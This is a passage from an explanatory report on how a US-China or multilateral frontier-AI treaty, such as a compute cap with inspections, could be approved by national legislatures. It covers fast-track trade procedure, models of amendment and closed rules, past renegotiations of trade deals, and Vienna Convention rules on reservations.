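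A president could use such an agreement to set up an AI incident channel, share the results of government tests or restrain the government's own projects. He could not use it to cap private training, because he would have no law to enforce. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) surveys the statutes he might try and concludes that a full licensing system for creating frontier models would almost certainly require a new statute. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supply, to make developers report on large training runs. Another part of the Act allows the President to direct scarce materials and facilities, and in theory he could use it to withhold AI chips from unlicensed developers. No president has used that power since the Cold War. The Act also protects companies from competition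 law when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. The Institute suggests that these agreements could include a pause in the growth of training runs, though any company could decline to join. When the Institute was writing, the Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

In 2026 the executive showed how much power it has over existing models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) says export control law is the likely basis for the order and a plausible one, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. He argues that Congress must set proper standards if the government wants to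 switch models on and off. The same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress suggests that OpenAI had Anthropic's case in mind.

None of this gives the President control over an American company training a model in Texas for its own use. The June 2026 executive order on AI set up only a voluntary review of frontier models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without pointing to a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. A president could promise Beijing to pressure American developers, and the pressure might well work, but Chinese negotiators would be unwise to accept that promise in exchange for a binding limit on their own companies.

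A US president can make a **political commitment** without a vote and drop it just as easily. This route suits statements of principle about military AI. The State Department relied only on the President's constitutional powers for the multilateral *Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

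Congress does not always learn what the executive has agreed with other countries. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, the State Department must send Congress binding international agreements and the more important non-binding ones. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, cites an official audit of 311 such documents, nearly a third of which the department had sent late. The Act also exempts non-binding deals that rest on the Pentagon's authority. It requires officials to put oral agreements in writing if they are legally binding, but has no equally clear rule for oral political commitments. The department may therefore have no duty to write down what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a television interview in which Bessent spoke first of human involvement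 in "any military decisions" and later only of a "major military operation".

Some senators want much more than that. On 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit was due to begin, Chris Van Hollen and 16 colleagues asked Trump in a letter for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. They wanted the two governments to discuss technical ways to check compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that they asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and compared the task to arms control with the Soviet Union.

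All 17 senators who signed the letter were Democrats. Even if they all voted for the resulting treaty, it would need 50 more votes in a full Senate. The letter is evidence that some senators would accept a fairly strict agreement, but because a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, approval would depend on senators who did not sign.

### China: one committee and the leadership behind it

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to approve important treaties. The Committee has about 170 members, usually meets every two months, and passes many of the country's laws. Under a 1990 law on treaty-making, the Foreign Ministry submits the text to the State Council, China's cabinet, which reviews it and sends it to the Committee. The Committee decides by a majority of its members, and the President then ratifies the treaty.

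The Committee must approve political treaties, border treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any agreement whose own terms call for ratification. The State Council can approve less important agreements by itself. A compute cap would almost certainly need the Committee's approval, but an arrangement for reporting AI incidents might need only the State Council's.

The vote would be a formality if the Communist Party's leaders wanted the treaty. In Putnam's terms, the approvers who matter are Xi and the small group around him, and any ministries, companies and military commanders whose objections they take seriously. Outsiders can't easily observe their win-set. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and still has not ratified it, so a Chinese signature doesn't guarantee ratification either. The leadership can delay a treaty for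 decades without anyone voting against it.

This system has an advantage for a compute cap, because the Committee that approves the treaty can also change Chinese law to match. It is less helpful to a Chinese negotiator who wants to use Schelling's tactic, because American negotiators would not believe that the Standing Committee might reject the treaty. A claim that the army would never accept inspectors would be more believable, though just as hard to check.

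### The European Union: consent without amendment

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union divides approval between two institutions. The Council, where ministers from the 27 governments vote, authorises the negotiations and the signature. It later decides whether to ratify the agreement, which the EU calls "concluding" it. Approval in the Council usually needs votes from at least 15 governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population, although some subjects require unanimity.

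The European Parliament must consent before the Council concludes an agreement in any field where the two make laws together under the ordinary legislative procedure. The regulation of AI products is one such field. Parliament can block an agreement by refusing consent, but it can't amend the text. In February 2010 it rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank data, and it consented to a revised version that July.

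In March 2026 the European Parliament consented to the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU had already signed the convention, and the vote cleared the way for the EU to ratify it in May, though European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes the vote as approval of the signature. Members gave up very little by consenting. The proposed decision, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), attached the finished text and stated that the EU would implement it only through the AI Act and other EU law.

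A majority of more than four to one for a treaty that required no new rules is weak evidence of support for a compute cap. The Parliament's debate in October 2026 is somewhat stronger evidence. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports broad support for international cooperation that includes the United States and China. The German Green Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty", and the German conservative Axel Voss proposed inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But members disagreed sharply about domestic regulation, and a cap would be domestic regulation as well as foreign policy.

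The Council may be the harder of the two to persuade. In the same debate, the European Commission, the EU's executive, said a proposed law on liability for harm from AI had failed because national governments were reluctant.

Approval takes much longer if an agreement is "mixed", meaning that part of it falls within powers the member states have kept. The EU and all 27 member states must then approve it, each state under its own constitution. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, has applied provisionally since 2017 while national parliaments consider it.

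A compute cap that covered military laboratories would probably be mixed, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Negotiators could avoid 27 extra approvals by leaving those laboratories out, but the cap would then have a large gap. The member states could not easily act without the EU, which generally has the sole power to make international agreements that would affect common EU rules. The AI Act already has special rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 23 EU countries that belong to NATO might therefore need the EU's permission or participation to join the compute cap imagined earlier.

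### The United Kingdom: approval by silence

In the United Kingdom, the government negotiates, signs and ratifies treaties. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and it may ratify the treaty if neither house votes against it in that time. The government doesn't have to arrange a debate or a vote, so most treaties go through without either.

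If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government can explain why it still wants to ratify, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can in principle keep objecting forever, while the House of Lords can only make the government explain its decision. The Act also lets ministers skip the procedure in exceptional cases. In the Act's first 15 years, the Commons never used it to block a treaty, which isn't surprising, since British governments usually control the Commons and much of its timetable.

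A treaty doesn't change British law by itself, so a compute cap would also need an act of Parliament that bound companies and created powers to inspect them. Governments normally get such legislation passed before they ratify. Members of Parliament would have the most influence at this stage, because they can amend the bill but not the treaty. If they raised the cap above the level in the treaty, the government would have to reverse the change, renegotiate the treaty, or leave it unratified.

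## Why would negotiators forbid changes to the text, and does it work?

Negotiators send an agreement home as a fixed text mainly because its terms depend on each other, so amending one can undo a trade elsewhere in the text. The United States might accept a lower compute cap than it wanted in return for inspections of China's data centres, and China might allow those inspections only because its own inspectors would get the same access in America. If Congress struck out the Chinese inspectors' access, China would stop admitting American inspectors, and the United States would have little reason to keep the low cap. Diplomats call an agreement built this way a package deal, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea is the best-known example.

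The prospect of amendments also makes bargaining harder before any legislature votes. A government that expects a foreign legislature to demand more will hold back a concession. If both governments do this, each offers less than it is willing to give, and they may miss a deal that both would have accepted.

Amending an agreement can leave a legislature worse off. Suppose strictness is measured from 0, meaning no agreement, to 10, meaning a ban on nearly all frontier training. The legislature wants a 3 and dislikes each point above or below it equally. The foreign partner won't accept less than 5, so the negotiators settle on 5. In a yes-or-no vote, the legislature passes the text because 5 is two points from what it wants and no agreement is three points away. If legislators amend the text to 3 instead, the partner leaves and there is no agreement.

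A partner that expected the amendment might ask for 7 at the start, to leave itself some room. But if the legislature then voted on the unamended text, it would reject the agreement, because 7 is four points from what the legislature wants.

### Why would a legislature amend a deal it wants?

Legislators who knew the partner's minimum would leave the text at 5, and nobody would need a rule against amendments. Usually they don't know it, and they have reason to distrust what they hear, because the partner gains by exaggerating its minimum. If they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the partner would accept 3, amending is a reasonable gamble. Passing the text leaves them two points from their goal for certain, while amending it leaves them three points away only if the partner refuses. The gamble is better still if they expect the partner to offer 5 again after refusing.

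Individual legislators have their own reasons to amend a treaty. One whose district contains a large data centre can take credit for exempting it, while the whole legislature shares the blame if the treaty fails. Other members will then want exemptions too, and they can trade votes to get them. Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2012), in *When is it Optimal to Delegate*, modelled this competition among members of Congress over trade protection. In their model, Congress is more likely to give up its power to amend when industries are similar in size and spread evenly across districts, because the competition then hurts everyone most.

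Opponents can also use an amendment to kill an agreement. Suppose 60 members of a 100-member legislature prefer a strictness of 5 to no agreement, and the other 40 want no agreement. If 15 of the supporters propose 3 because they prefer it, the 40 opponents can vote with them and pass the amendment by 55 to 45. The partner then leaves, and the opponents defeat the agreement without winning a vote against it.

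A partner may have more to fear from an amendment it feels forced to accept than from one that drives it away. In *Fast-Track Authority*, Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2020) consider a small country negotiating a trade deal with the United States. During the talks, its firms spend money preparing for the American market, by improving their products and finding distributors, and they can't recover it if the deal collapses. Once they have spent it, Congress can tighten the terms and the small country may still accept, even though it is now worse off than if it had never negotiated. A government that foresees this will refuse to start talks until Congress gives up the power to amend. The ban on amendments then benefits the United States as well as the small country.

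The same problem could arise with AI if one country moved its chips into monitored facilities before the other's legislature voted. That legislature could demand more, knowing that its partner had already paid much of the cost. Governments could avoid this by taking expensive steps only after the agreement enters into force, but they would lose the early protection that provisional application is meant to provide.

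### How far can a yes-or-no vote push a legislature?

A fixed text protects the negotiated bargain, but it also gives power to whoever writes it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much by modelling a local official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and can put one proposal to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending falls to a level that the law has already set. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority would prefer to that fallback.

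In the treaty example, the legislature wants 3 and gets 0 if it votes no. It would accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. A government that wanted strict limits could therefore agree on 6 instead of 5 with a willing partner, and the legislature would approve it despite being no better off than with no agreement.

The worse the legislature considers the outcome of rejection, the more whoever writes the text can demand. In the table, the legislature always wants 3, and only its view of rejection changes.

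| What legislators expect if they vote no | How far this is from what they want | Strictest text they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Existing limits, equivalent to 2 on the scale, stay in place | 1 point | 4 |
| Existing limits, equivalent to 1 on the scale, stay in place | 2 points | 5 |
| No limits | 3 points | 6 |
| No limits, after an AI accident has made them seem more dangerous | 5 points | 8 |

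With fairly good limits already in place, the legislature would reject the partner's minimum of 5. After a frightening accident, it might accept 8, even though its ideal agreement is still 3. A real legislature might also change its ideal after an accident, and it would know that domestic limits do not restrain a foreign developer.

The same power can produce an agreement that is too weak. A legislature that wanted 8 would still prefer 1 to nothing. If the partner was willing, a government anxious to protect its AI companies could offer the legislature a 1 and tell critics that the alternative was no treaty.

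Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model on school budgets in Oregon. School boards there could levy an amount based on the district's 1916 spending, rising by 6% a year, without a vote. If the model was right, districts with a small 1916 base should spend more than similar districts with a large one, because their voters faced a worse fallback if they rejected the proposed budget. The model also implies that voters can gain by letting officials raise some money without a vote, since this makes a threat to close the schools less believable.

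The model exaggerates a government's power over its legislature because it assumes a single vote and a government that knows exactly what legislators want. If legislators think that rejecting a text will lead to a better one, as it did when the European Parliament rejected the bank-data agreement in 2010, their fallback is better than 0 and they can refuse a 6. A government that isn't sure of the most they will accept will also propose somewhat less than that.

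Still, the model makes the democratic objection to fixed texts precise. Elected legislators may all want a less strict agreement that the partner would accept, but they can't propose it. The law-review article *Trade and the Separation of Powers* adds that legislators' attachment to local interests, usually treated as the reason to keep them away from trade deals, has undervalued benefits. With an AI treaty, for example, a legislator whose district has a large research university might notice that a definition of "training run" would cover harmless scientific work.

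One answer is an early mandate: the legislature sets limits before the talks begin. If it tells its negotiators to accept nothing stricter than 5, they can't agree to a 6. But the legislature has to set the limit before it knows what the partner will accept, and a limit of 4 would rule out any deal. If the mandate is public, the partner also learns that it can safely hold out for 5.

### Open and closed rules

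Political scientists call a procedure that allows amendments an open rule and one that allows only a yes-or-no vote a closed rule. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, compared the two in a model of legislators dividing money among their districts. A randomly chosen legislator makes the first proposal, which needs majority approval. The money loses value with each new round of bargaining.

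Suppose five members are dividing $25, which loses 20% of its value each round. Under a closed rule, they vote on the first proposal immediately. If it fails, each member can expect a fifth of the remaining $20 in the next round, or $4. The proposer therefore offers $4 each to two colleagues, keeps $17 and gives the other two nothing. The proposal passes in the first round by three votes to two.

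Under an open rule, another member, chosen at random, can either endorse the proposal or replace it with an amendment. Members now have a better chance of improving a later proposal, so the proposer has to offer two allies about $6 each and keeps only $13. Half the time, the member chosen is one of the two who would get nothing, and that member proposes an amendment, which delays the decision. Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts that allowing amendments makes the shares more equal and the process slower.

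Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested these predictions with students who divided real money in groups of five. Under the closed rule, 2 of 55 first proposals failed. Under the open rule, 14 of 55 failed, about half as many as the model predicted. Successful proposers kept an average of $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open one. The students were much fairer than the model predicted, partly because they rejected every offer below $4 and nearly always accepted $5. But under the closed rule they gradually learned to exclude members. In the last five of fifteen elections, about two thirds of closed-rule proposals gave two members almost nothing, compared with 4% of open-rule proposals.

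Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found an error in the reasoning behind Baron and Ferejohn's original predictions. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who would amend a proposal would also vote against it, but a member might want to amend it and still vote for it to avoid more delay. After correcting this error, Britz and Gersbach found that open rules produce longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. The delay can be so harmful that every member, before knowing who will propose, would prefer a closed rule.

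These models leave out the foreign partner. A legislature that amends its own budget risks delay at worst, but one that amends a treaty may lose it. The case for a closed rule is therefore stronger for treaties than these models imply. In them, a closed rule also lets a government win by satisfying a bare majority and ignoring everyone else. This weakness would matter for an AI agreement, because the people ignored may try to leave it when they take power.

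Because open rules work better in small groups, Britz and Gersbach suggest a compromise in which a committee that represents the whole legislature could debate and amend a proposal before the legislature votes yes or no. The United States had already adopted a version of this for trade.

### The American fast track

At the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, American negotiators accepted agreements on customs valuation and on duties against unfairly cheap imports. According to Brookings, some members of Congress thought the President had exceeded his negotiating authority, which covered only tariffs. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress insisted on approving such agreements by legislation, and in return promised foreign governments a prompt vote without amendments. The procedure became known as fast track, and later as trade promotion authority.

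The U.S. Code's *Bills implementing trade agreements on nontariff barriers* banned amendments to the bill that approved the agreement and changed American law to match it. The presiding officer could not even consider a request to lift the ban by unanimous consent. The President wrote the bill, and party leaders in both houses introduced it on the day he submitted the agreement. Committees had 45 days in session to consider it, after which it went to the full house whether or not they had finished. Each house then had 15 days to hold a final vote and could debate the bill for at most 20 hours. Tax measures, which the House must pass first, had a slightly longer timetable. The whole process could take no more than 90 days in session.

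The time limit mattered most in the Senate, because it removed the usual need for 60 votes to end debate. The ban on amendments also solved a problem within Congress, which has no way to force its two houses to agree on a single version of a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*. If each house could pass its own amendments, both could meet the deadline without agreeing on a bill.

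Congress tried to make up for losing the power to amend by gaining influence earlier. The 2015 version of the law listed objectives for the negotiators and required them to consult Congress throughout the talks. The President also had to publish each agreement 60 days before signing it. Before he submitted the bill, the main committees usually held a "mock markup", a rehearsal in which they debated a draft and voted on amendments that did not bind him. If a committee thought he had ignored Congress, it could start a process to remove the bill's fast-track protection.

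Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigned against fast track, objected that Congress still had no way to certify, before the President signed, that the negotiators had met its objectives. At a mock markup for a trade agreement with Oman, for example, the Senate Finance Committee voted unanimously for an amendment to remove trade benefits from goods made with slave labour. The Bush administration left it out, arguing that fast track did not allow such additions and that existing law already barred imports made with forced labour. Congress approved the agreement anyway. The committee could make its views public, but it couldn't change the bill without risking the whole agreement.

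### Did fast track produce agreements?

Congress has approved 17 trade agreements since 1979, all but a small one with Jordan through fast track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*. Congress ultimately approved every agreement that a president submitted under the procedure, according to the Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022).

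This record looks better than it is, because presidents choose what to submit and when. The Obama administration signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, in February 2016 but never sent it to Congress, where it lacked support. President Trump withdrew from it the following January. The agreement doesn't count as a failure of fast track, although it failed at the stage fast track was meant to ease.

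The most detailed statistical study, *Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2007), examined why members of Congress supported fast track by analysing every vote on granting or extending it from 1974 to 2002. Members whose districts depended more on industries that compete with imports were significantly less likely to vote for it. Members from exporting districts took account of how protectionist the rest of Congress was. In the paper's model, such members may vote against fast track because they expect, as in Schelling's conjecture, that a protectionist Congress would win better terms from a foreign government than a president eager for a deal would.

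Their model also implies that agreements made without fast track would favour the United States, so foreign governments would avoid negotiating them. This can't be tested directly with the voting data. A better test would compare similar negotiations with and without fast track, but there are too few without it. VoxEU gives the example of Chile, which completed no trade agreement with the United States during the eight years when presidents lacked fast track, but completed one in 2003, soon after Congress renewed it. Celik and colleagues report that Hermann von Bertrab, Mexico's chief negotiator for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), also thought governments would hesitate even to start talks without fast track.

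But governments did begin the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks without fast-track authority, expecting Congress to renew it in time. Congress renewed it in June 2015, and the negotiators finished that October. This order suggests that governments may be willing to start talks while amendments are still possible, but will save their final concessions until amendments are ruled out. It is only one case, however, and the approaching American election gave everyone another reason to hurry.

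### The deals Congress reopened

Governments sometimes renegotiate trade agreements after signing them, even when the text is supposed to be fixed. *Does the United States Renegotiate Its Trade Agreements after They Are Signed?*, a 2019 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, examined the 12 American trade agreements that followed NAFTA and found that governments had modified six of them after signature. All six gained side letters, which are separate written understandings between the governments, and in three cases the governments also reopened the text itself.

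The first large reopening followed an election. The United States and Peru signed a trade agreement in April 2006, and Peru's Congress approved it that June. In November, Democrats won control of the US House of Representatives and could now block the agreement. They wanted stronger protection for workers and the environment, and on 10 May 2007 they and the Bush administration settled on new terms for the agreements with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea. Peru accepted the changes, and its Congress had to vote again. The US House then approved the agreement by 285 to 132. Two years earlier, it had approved a similar agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic by only 217 to 215.

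The other three agreements still faced delays after the May 2007 settlement. In April 2008 President Bush submitted the Colombian agreement against the wishes of House leaders, and the House voted to suspend the fast-track deadline. The law allowed this because it recognised each house's constitutional right to change its own rules at any time. Celik and colleagues assume that damage to its reputation would deter Congress from breaking its promise not to amend a deal. The House broke its promise of a prompt vote on the Colombian agreement, though it did not amend the text. Congress approved all three agreements in 2011, after President Obama had renegotiated the Korean one to help American carmakers.

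The United States, Mexico and Canada signed the USMCA, the successor to NAFTA, in November 2018. Democrats had just won back the House, and they refused to hold a vote until the Trump administration renegotiated parts of the text. On 10 December 2019 the three governments signed a protocol that amended the agreement. The protocol stopped any of them from blocking a dispute panel and created a fast procedure for complaints about workers' rights at individual factories. It also removed a guarantee of ten years' protection for the makers of certain expensive drugs. The House approved the revised agreement nine days later by 385 to 41, and the Senate followed in January by 89 to 10. Mexico's Senate, which had approved the original in June, had to approve the changes too.

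Fast track prohibited amendments only after the President had submitted a bill, so in both cases Congress made its demands before then. This was safer than amending the bill. In the treaty example, legislators who amend a 5 to a 3 reject the 5 before they know whether the partner will accept the 3. If they have their government ask the partner first, they can still vote for the 5 should the partner refuse. The government can also offer the partner something in return and bring all the changes back as one package.

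The ban on amendments therefore reduced the number of people who could reopen a deal, but it did not stop the majority party in the House from doing so. This was still useful, because foreign governments had to deal with one set of demands instead of hundreds of members. But reopening the USMCA weakened some of the replies to the democratic objection, since publishing a draft does little for the public if negotiators replace it at the last minute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committees held no mock markup of the revised agreement, and Congress did not see the new text before the bill arrived.

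Expecting China to behave as Peru and Mexico did would be risky. Both countries depended heavily on the American market, and their exporters had a lot to lose. China could more easily refuse a second round of demands on AI, or answer with its own. A government that has seen its partner reopen a signed deal also has good reason to hold back concessions next time, which a fixed text is meant to prevent.

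Bringing legislators into the talks could reduce the need to reopen a deal. In 1945 President Roosevelt put senior senators from both parties, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, on the American delegation that negotiated the United Nations Charter. The Senate approved the Charter that July by 89 to 2. President Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace talks in 1919, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Political conditions were very different in the two cases, so the presence of senators can't explain the whole difference. But legislators who take part in the bargaining can see what the partner gave in return for an unpopular clause, and they can object while the clause is still easy to change. They may also grow attached to the result and examine it less critically than their colleagues do. And if an election changes the majority before the vote, as in 2006 and 2018, the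 legislators who took part may no longer be the ones whose support matters.

### Voting separately on separable parts

If negotiators divide an agreement into parts that each work on their own, legislatures can reject one part without undoing the bargains in the others. An agreement between the United States and China might contain a compute cap, inspections to enforce it, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The cap and the inspections belong together because neither country would accept the cap without a way to check the other's compliance. The incident channel would be useful even without the cap. The two governments could put it in a separate agreement, so that a legislature that rejected the cap could still approve the channel.

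Separate votes can block a whole package if its parts depend on each other. In June 2015 the House voted separately on two parts of a bill to renew fast track. It approved the trade procedure by 219 to 211, but voted 302 to 126 against an aid programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Many Democrats who normally supported the aid voted against it to stop fast track. Both parts had to pass, so the bill stalled. Congressional leaders then split the two parts into separate measures, and both became law within weeks.

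Negotiators therefore need to decide which parts are separable before they sign, by asking each government whether it would still accept one part if the other country rejected the rest. Some governments will say no for tactical reasons. The United States might refuse to separate the incident channel from the inspections, for example, because it hopes China's interest in the channel will help get the inspections approved. This could work, but a vote against inspections would then leave the two countries without an agreed way to warn each other about a dangerous model.

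## Can a party accept an agreement but not all of its terms?

Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state can accept part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Articles 19 to 23 make a large exception for reservations, and negotiators can also write choices and exemptions into the text. These options make a fixed text easier to approve, because a legislature that dislikes one term no longer has to reject the whole treaty. They also let a government keep its partners' concessions while taking back part of its own.

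### Reservations, declarations, options and opt-outs

Suppose the compute cap obliges every party to admit resident inspectors to its largest data centres. A government that wants to keep them out of its military data centres could make a reservation when it signs or ratifies. If it does so when it signs, it normally has to confirm the reservation when it ratifies. After ratifying, it can't add a new reservation if another party opposes it.

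The International Law Commission adopted detailed guidelines on reservations in August 2011. Under these guidelines, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), whether a statement is a reservation depends on its intended legal effect, and its title is only a clue. Because the treaty requires inspectors, a government would be making a reservation if it announced that it would instead monitor its military data centres with its own software, which it considered just as good.

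An interpretive declaration states what a government takes a term to mean. A government might declare, for example, that "training run" does not include small adjustments to a finished model. If that is a fair reading of the text, the government's obligations stay the same. If the text plainly covers such adjustments, the declaration is really a reservation. The rules for reservations also apply when a government makes its consent to the treaty conditional on its reading.

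If the cap had an option clause that allowed monitoring devices instead of resident inspectors, a government that chose the devices would not be making a reservation, and other parties would have no right to object. Article 17 requires only that the government make its choice clear.

An opt-out clause lets a party exempt itself from a duty that would otherwise apply. An opt-in clause applies a duty only to parties that choose it. The other parties can also agree to exempt one named state, as EU governments did for Denmark.

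Reservations, in the legal sense, exist only for treaties among three or more parties. If the US Senate attached a "reservation" to a treaty with China alone, it would be asking China to renegotiate.

### What happens when another state objects?

Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only other specified reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Article 20 lets each of the other states respond individually, unless the treaty itself authorises the reservation, in which case it doesn't need their acceptance.

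Suppose China ratifies the 33-state cap but excludes its military data centres from inspection. Britain accepts the reservation, Canada does not reply and the United States objects. Under the ordinary rules, China becomes a party once Britain accepts, provided the treaty is in force. Neither Britain nor China can then inspect the other's military data centres. Canada's silence counts as acceptance after 12 months and has the same effect. Britain and Canada must still admit each other's inspectors, because China's reservation doesn't change their obligations to each other.

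The American objection achieves little. Unless the United States definitely refuses to have the treaty in force with China, Article 21 removes the inspection duty between them to the extent of the reservation, so American inspectors stay out of the military data centres, as China wanted. If the United States does refuse, it also loses its right to inspect China's civilian data centres.

Governments have tried to discourage states from rejecting individual terms by withholding other terms in return. Algeria joined the Vienna Convention with a reservation about the settlement of disputes. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the Netherlands objected and excluded from its treaty relations with Algeria the provisions to which the Convention's conciliation procedure applies. If China rejected military inspections, the United States could likewise refuse to be bound by the cap toward China.

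But a cap on training runs is hard to suspend towards only one country. If the United States let a developer exceed the cap to retaliate against China, it would also break its promise to Britain. Reciprocity works much better for inspections, since a government can turn away one country's inspectors and admit another's.

Under Article 22, a government can withdraw its reservation at any time without asking the others. This could help a president whose legislature insisted on a reservation that a later legislature no longer wanted.

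### The Genocide Convention and the purpose of a treaty

The older, stricter rule required every party to consent to a reservation. It came under pressure after the United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, because several states wanted to join without accepting its clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly asked the Court whether a state could be a party if some of the others objected to its reservation.

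The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion Concerning Reservations to the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (1951) held, by seven votes to five, that a state could join the Genocide Convention while rejecting some of its terms through a reservation, provided the reservation was compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. The Court left each state to judge compatibility for itself, so one party could regard a reserving state as a member while another did not. The Court admitted that this was a real disadvantage and noted that an article on reservations in the Convention could have prevented it.

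The judges were lenient for reasons particular to genocide. The Convention was meant for the whole world, and states joined it out of a common interest, not for individual advantage. Excluding a country over a minor reservation would have defeated that purpose. The approach still has practical effects. In May 2025 the Court dropped Sudan's genocide case against the United Arab Emirates because the Emirates had a reservation to the disputes clause. Lawyers still argue about such reservations, as the University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* describes.

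A compute cap would depend on reciprocity in a way that a ban on genocide does not. A government that forbids its own companies to commit genocide loses nothing if another country refuses to join. But if it stops them from training larger models, it may lose a military or commercial lead, and it accepts that loss because its rivals accept the same limit. An exception for one rival would therefore change the deal for every party.

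### Would every party have to accept a reservation?

Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention keeps the old unanimity rule for treaties of this kind. A reservation needs every party's acceptance when the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's object and purpose together show that applying the whole treaty between all the parties is "an essential condition of the consent of each one".

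The purpose of a frontier AI agreement fits this description well. If the United States accepts a cap because China accepts the same cap and inspections, an exemption for Chinese military laboratories removes the United States' reason to accept it.

The number of negotiators is a harder test because Article 20(2) sets no maximum. Five governments would surely be a limited number and 190 would not, but the answer is uncertain for the imagined treaty among China and NATO's 32 members. The test also fits AI poorly because it counts negotiating states, while the danger depends on which states have frontier developers. A worldwide negotiation would weaken the case for unanimity even if only two countries could build the most capable models.

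The words "each one" create another problem, because Portugal's consent might depend on American and Chinese participation but not on what Iceland does. If the text already contains generous options and exemptions, a government will also struggle to argue that every term must apply to everyone.

Article 20(2) would probably cover a strict cap negotiated by a few states, including the United States and China. It might also cover the 33-state version, at least for the cap and its inspections, but negotiators shouldn't rely on it. They could instead write the unanimity rule into the treaty or prohibit reservations. If the treaty also founded an international inspection agency, each reservation might instead need acceptance by the agency's competent body under Article 20(3), unless the treaty provided otherwise.

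Even a clear unanimity rule has limits. Silence for 12 months counts as acceptance, so a foreign ministry that misses the deadline loses its right to object. Until then, nobody may know whether the reserving state is a party, and a developer can build a large data centre in under six months. Some parties are also less free to object than others. Portugal could legally block an American reservation, but 31 other governments might press it to give way because they might prefer a cap with an American exception to no cap.

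### Bound in full or not at all?

Suppose the United States ratifies the cap with a reservation for government laboratories, and a tribunal later finds the reservation invalid. Lawyers disagree about whether the United States is then bound by the whole cap or was never a party.

According to the Cambridge International Law Journal's *Habemus guidam*, the prevalent view in common law countries, including the United States and Britain, is that a state whose reservation is invalid is not bound by the treaty, because the reservation was an essential condition of its consent. The opposite approach removes the reservation and keeps the state bound by the treaty. The European Court of Human Rights took this approach in 1988, in a case brought by Marlène Belilos, whom the authorities in Lausanne had fined over an unauthorised demonstration. Switzerland had limited the right to a court through what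 it called an interpretive declaration. The judges treated the declaration as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the full European Convention on Human Rights.

A 2010 draft of the Commission's guide followed that second approach. According to a United Nations record of the debate, it would have made the state a party "without the benefit of the reservation". The final guide is a compromise that presumes the state is bound in full, unless the state has shown that it would not have joined on those terms. A state presumed to be bound may still say at any time that it does not intend to be bound without its reservation.

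This compromise suits human rights treaties, whose members rarely want to leave, but it would be risky for a compute cap. If the tribunal ruled against the United States, a president could declare that American consent had always depended on the exception, and the Senate's resolution would be good evidence for him. He could then argue that the United States was free of the treaty without giving the notice that withdrawal requires. If the treaty needed American ratification to enter into force, other governments might dispute whether it ever had. A safer text would name a body to rule on reservations before a ratification counts, and require each state to say in advance what follows if its reservation fails.

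### How the AI convention came to let governments choose

The Council of Europe's AI convention allows almost no reservations, but a dispute over private companies produced an option clause that has much of the same effect. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies and companies acting for them. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), the United States had pressed for a narrower scope from the first day. It had also persuaded the other governments to draft the text in closed meetings, without companies or campaign groups.

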